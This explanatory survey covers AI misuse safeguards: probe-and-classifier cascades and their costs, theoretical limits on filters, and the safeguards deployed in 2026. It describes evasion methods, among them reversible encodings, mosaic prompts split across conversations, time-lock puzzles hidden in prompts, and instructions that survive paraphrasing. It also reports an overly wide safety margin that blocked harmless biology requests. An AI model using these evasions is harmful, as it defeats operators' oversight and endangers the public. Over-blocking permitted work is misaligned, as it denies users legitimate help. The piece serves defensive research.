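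The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the small one uses 1 unit per exchange and the large one 3, then 1,000 exchanges use 1,000 + 100 × 3 = 1,300 units instead of 3,000. The single-exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system, but a newer model and more efficient software had already cut the large classifier's compute to a third, so adding the small classifier as a first stage saved roughly half.

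The final system goes further and uses a linear probe as its first stage. While the guarded model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

ψ_t contains the activations from every layer of the model at token t, and W and b are learned. A standard function turns z_t into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The activations at each token depend on all earlier tokens, including the prompt, so the probe is a kind of exchange classifier even though it doesn't process the text itself.

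The probe adds almost no computation because the guarded model has to compute the activations anyway. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

During training, the researchers average z_t over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. Writing z̄_t for this average, they weight the loss at each token by

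w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, a token with an average of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of a token with an average of −3. In a harmful response that begins "For plums, mix red with", the probe can therefore give the opening a low score at almost no cost, provided that it gives the recipe a high score when it arrives. In a harmless response, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty.

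The researchers tested a probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes were less alike than those of two text classifiers. The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for this average, but equal weights did almost as well.

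In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier, and the decision depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. When Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic in December 2025, it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but the paper's rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, so the fairer comparison is a reduction of about a third. The paper reports a 40-fold cost reduction relative to the single exchange classifier, while the final system is about 29 times cheaper than the separate classifiers.

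### Limits on judging text by its meaning

Two theoretical papers argue that filters have limits that better training can't remove. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with responses that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem, a result about computation, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in a permitted way, unless the rules permit every behaviour or none. A perfect filter for malicious code is therefore impossible.

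Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also rules out only a filter that judges every program correctly. A filter that blocks every program it can't verify would never release a harmful one, though it would block many harmless ones.

Their second argument applies to any text of limited length. It has three assumptions:

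1. The model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer when a user asks it to.
2. If an answer is forbidden, a transformed version is also forbidden for a user who can reverse the transformation.
3. The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

A filter might permit the response "Have a nice day" and forbid the recipe for purple. But some reversible transformation turns the recipe into "Have a nice day", so that response could be the encoded recipe, and the filter has to forbid it too. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted response, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

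The proof is valid, but it treats any possible disguise, however unlikely, as a reason to block. A user who has arranged for "Have a nice day" to mean this particular recipe must already know the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the answer needs a general rule that works on whatever the model writes. They also note that models often make mistakes when following complicated instructions, although tools for running code reduce these mistakes.

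The proof applies only to filters that lack the user's key for reversing the transformation. In a chat, the attacker usually has to explain the transformation to the model, and an exchange classifier can read that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues don't prove the same result for inputs. They argue that it can be impossible without running the model to tell what complicated instructions in a prompt will produce, but an exchange classifier runs after the model and can see its output.

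Reading the prompt doesn't help a filter catch what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. The attacker splits a forbidden task into harmless parts, asks for each part in a separate conversation and puts the answers together. For example, a user could ask in one conversation which two tubes of paint an artist packed, and in another how to blend any two paints evenly. Each exchange is permissible, so a filter that judges one conversation at a time should allow both. The attacker must know which parts to request and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should also use ordinary security measures, such as controlling access and monitoring users.

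### When no efficient filter exists

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that some models can't be protected by any fast prompt filter. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

In a small example of such a puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a person who knows the factors can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and millions of squarings, the puzzle's maker, who knows the primes, still finishes quickly, while everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

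In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and obeys the request. A prompt filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide such a puzzle, and that the filter is significantly faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the last assumption by pointing out that an operator with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. They also prove versions that hold against slower filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public cryptographic key.

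The theorem establishes that a vulnerable model exists for any suitable source of harmless prompts. It doesn't show that any commercial model is vulnerable in this way, and Ball and colleagues concede that the behavior of the model in their proof may be contrived. They respond that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. That is a good reason not to promise that a prompt filter will stop everything, but it doesn't help estimate how often one will fail.

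The argument also extends to defences that rewrite prompts, such as paraphrasing. The extension relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that show which model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, an attacker can use the same method to hide an instruction that survives that editing.

A hidden request can still lead to a plain response. If the paint chatbot solves the puzzle and writes "Mix red and blue", a response-level filter can block it without access to the puzzle. Ball and colleagues accept this, calling output filters "trivial to construct" when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful.

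Their theorem about output filters therefore concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They show that for every model there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The filter in the theorem reads both prompt and response, so the result covers exchange classifiers. It also covers response-level filters, which have less information.

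This is a weaker threat to filters against known dangers than it may seem. The proof allows any malicious model and any standard of harm, and it assumes the filter has no access to that standard. But experts can usually recognise plain-language instructions for a known weapon.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This conclusion only partly applies to a linear probe, because a probe reads the model's internal activations. The proofs leave open whether a probe would succeed where an outside filter fails.

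### What companies used in late 2026

Anthropic's public models have safeguards that check prompts and responses together, at least for cybersecurity. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier. The combined results of the probe and classifier determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic based the design on its constitutional classifiers and trained the system on harmful exchanges, with extra weight on long agentic tasks. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm usually leads to a weaker answer instead of no answer.

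Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model also has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and approved organisations can apply to use the same model under the name Mythos. Glukhov and colleagues recommended this kind of access control.

The 0.05% refusal rate doesn't describe these newer safeguards. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the newer one counts sessions rather than single queries and covers cybersecurity as well as biology. Anthropic had also set a wide "safety margin", blocking some harmless and low-risk requests so that harmful ones were less likely to get through. The margin proved too wide in biology, and in August the company reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by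 about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), though it continued to block dual-use work in virology and toxicology.

The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that classifiers protect the model in production, but not whether they read prompts, responses or both. OpenAI tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks without these classifiers. For earlier OpenAI systems, Cunningham and colleagues describe two stages: a fast classifier looks for sensitive topics such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines what the first one flags.

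Both companies also look for misuse that a single blocking decision would miss. Since June, Anthropic has asked Claude to assess the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a 1% false alarm rate. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't show what share of real misuse the method finds. A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for automatic blocking, but it is more acceptable when the result is a priority score for human review.

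Self-assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read a short instruction and write a few more tokens. However, Claude judges the conversation with the attacker's text still in front of it, which Bayoumi and colleagues avoided. OpenAI's "safety context" combines warning signs from several conversations, and the company tests it on cases of self-harm and violence in which the user's intent isn't clear from any single message.
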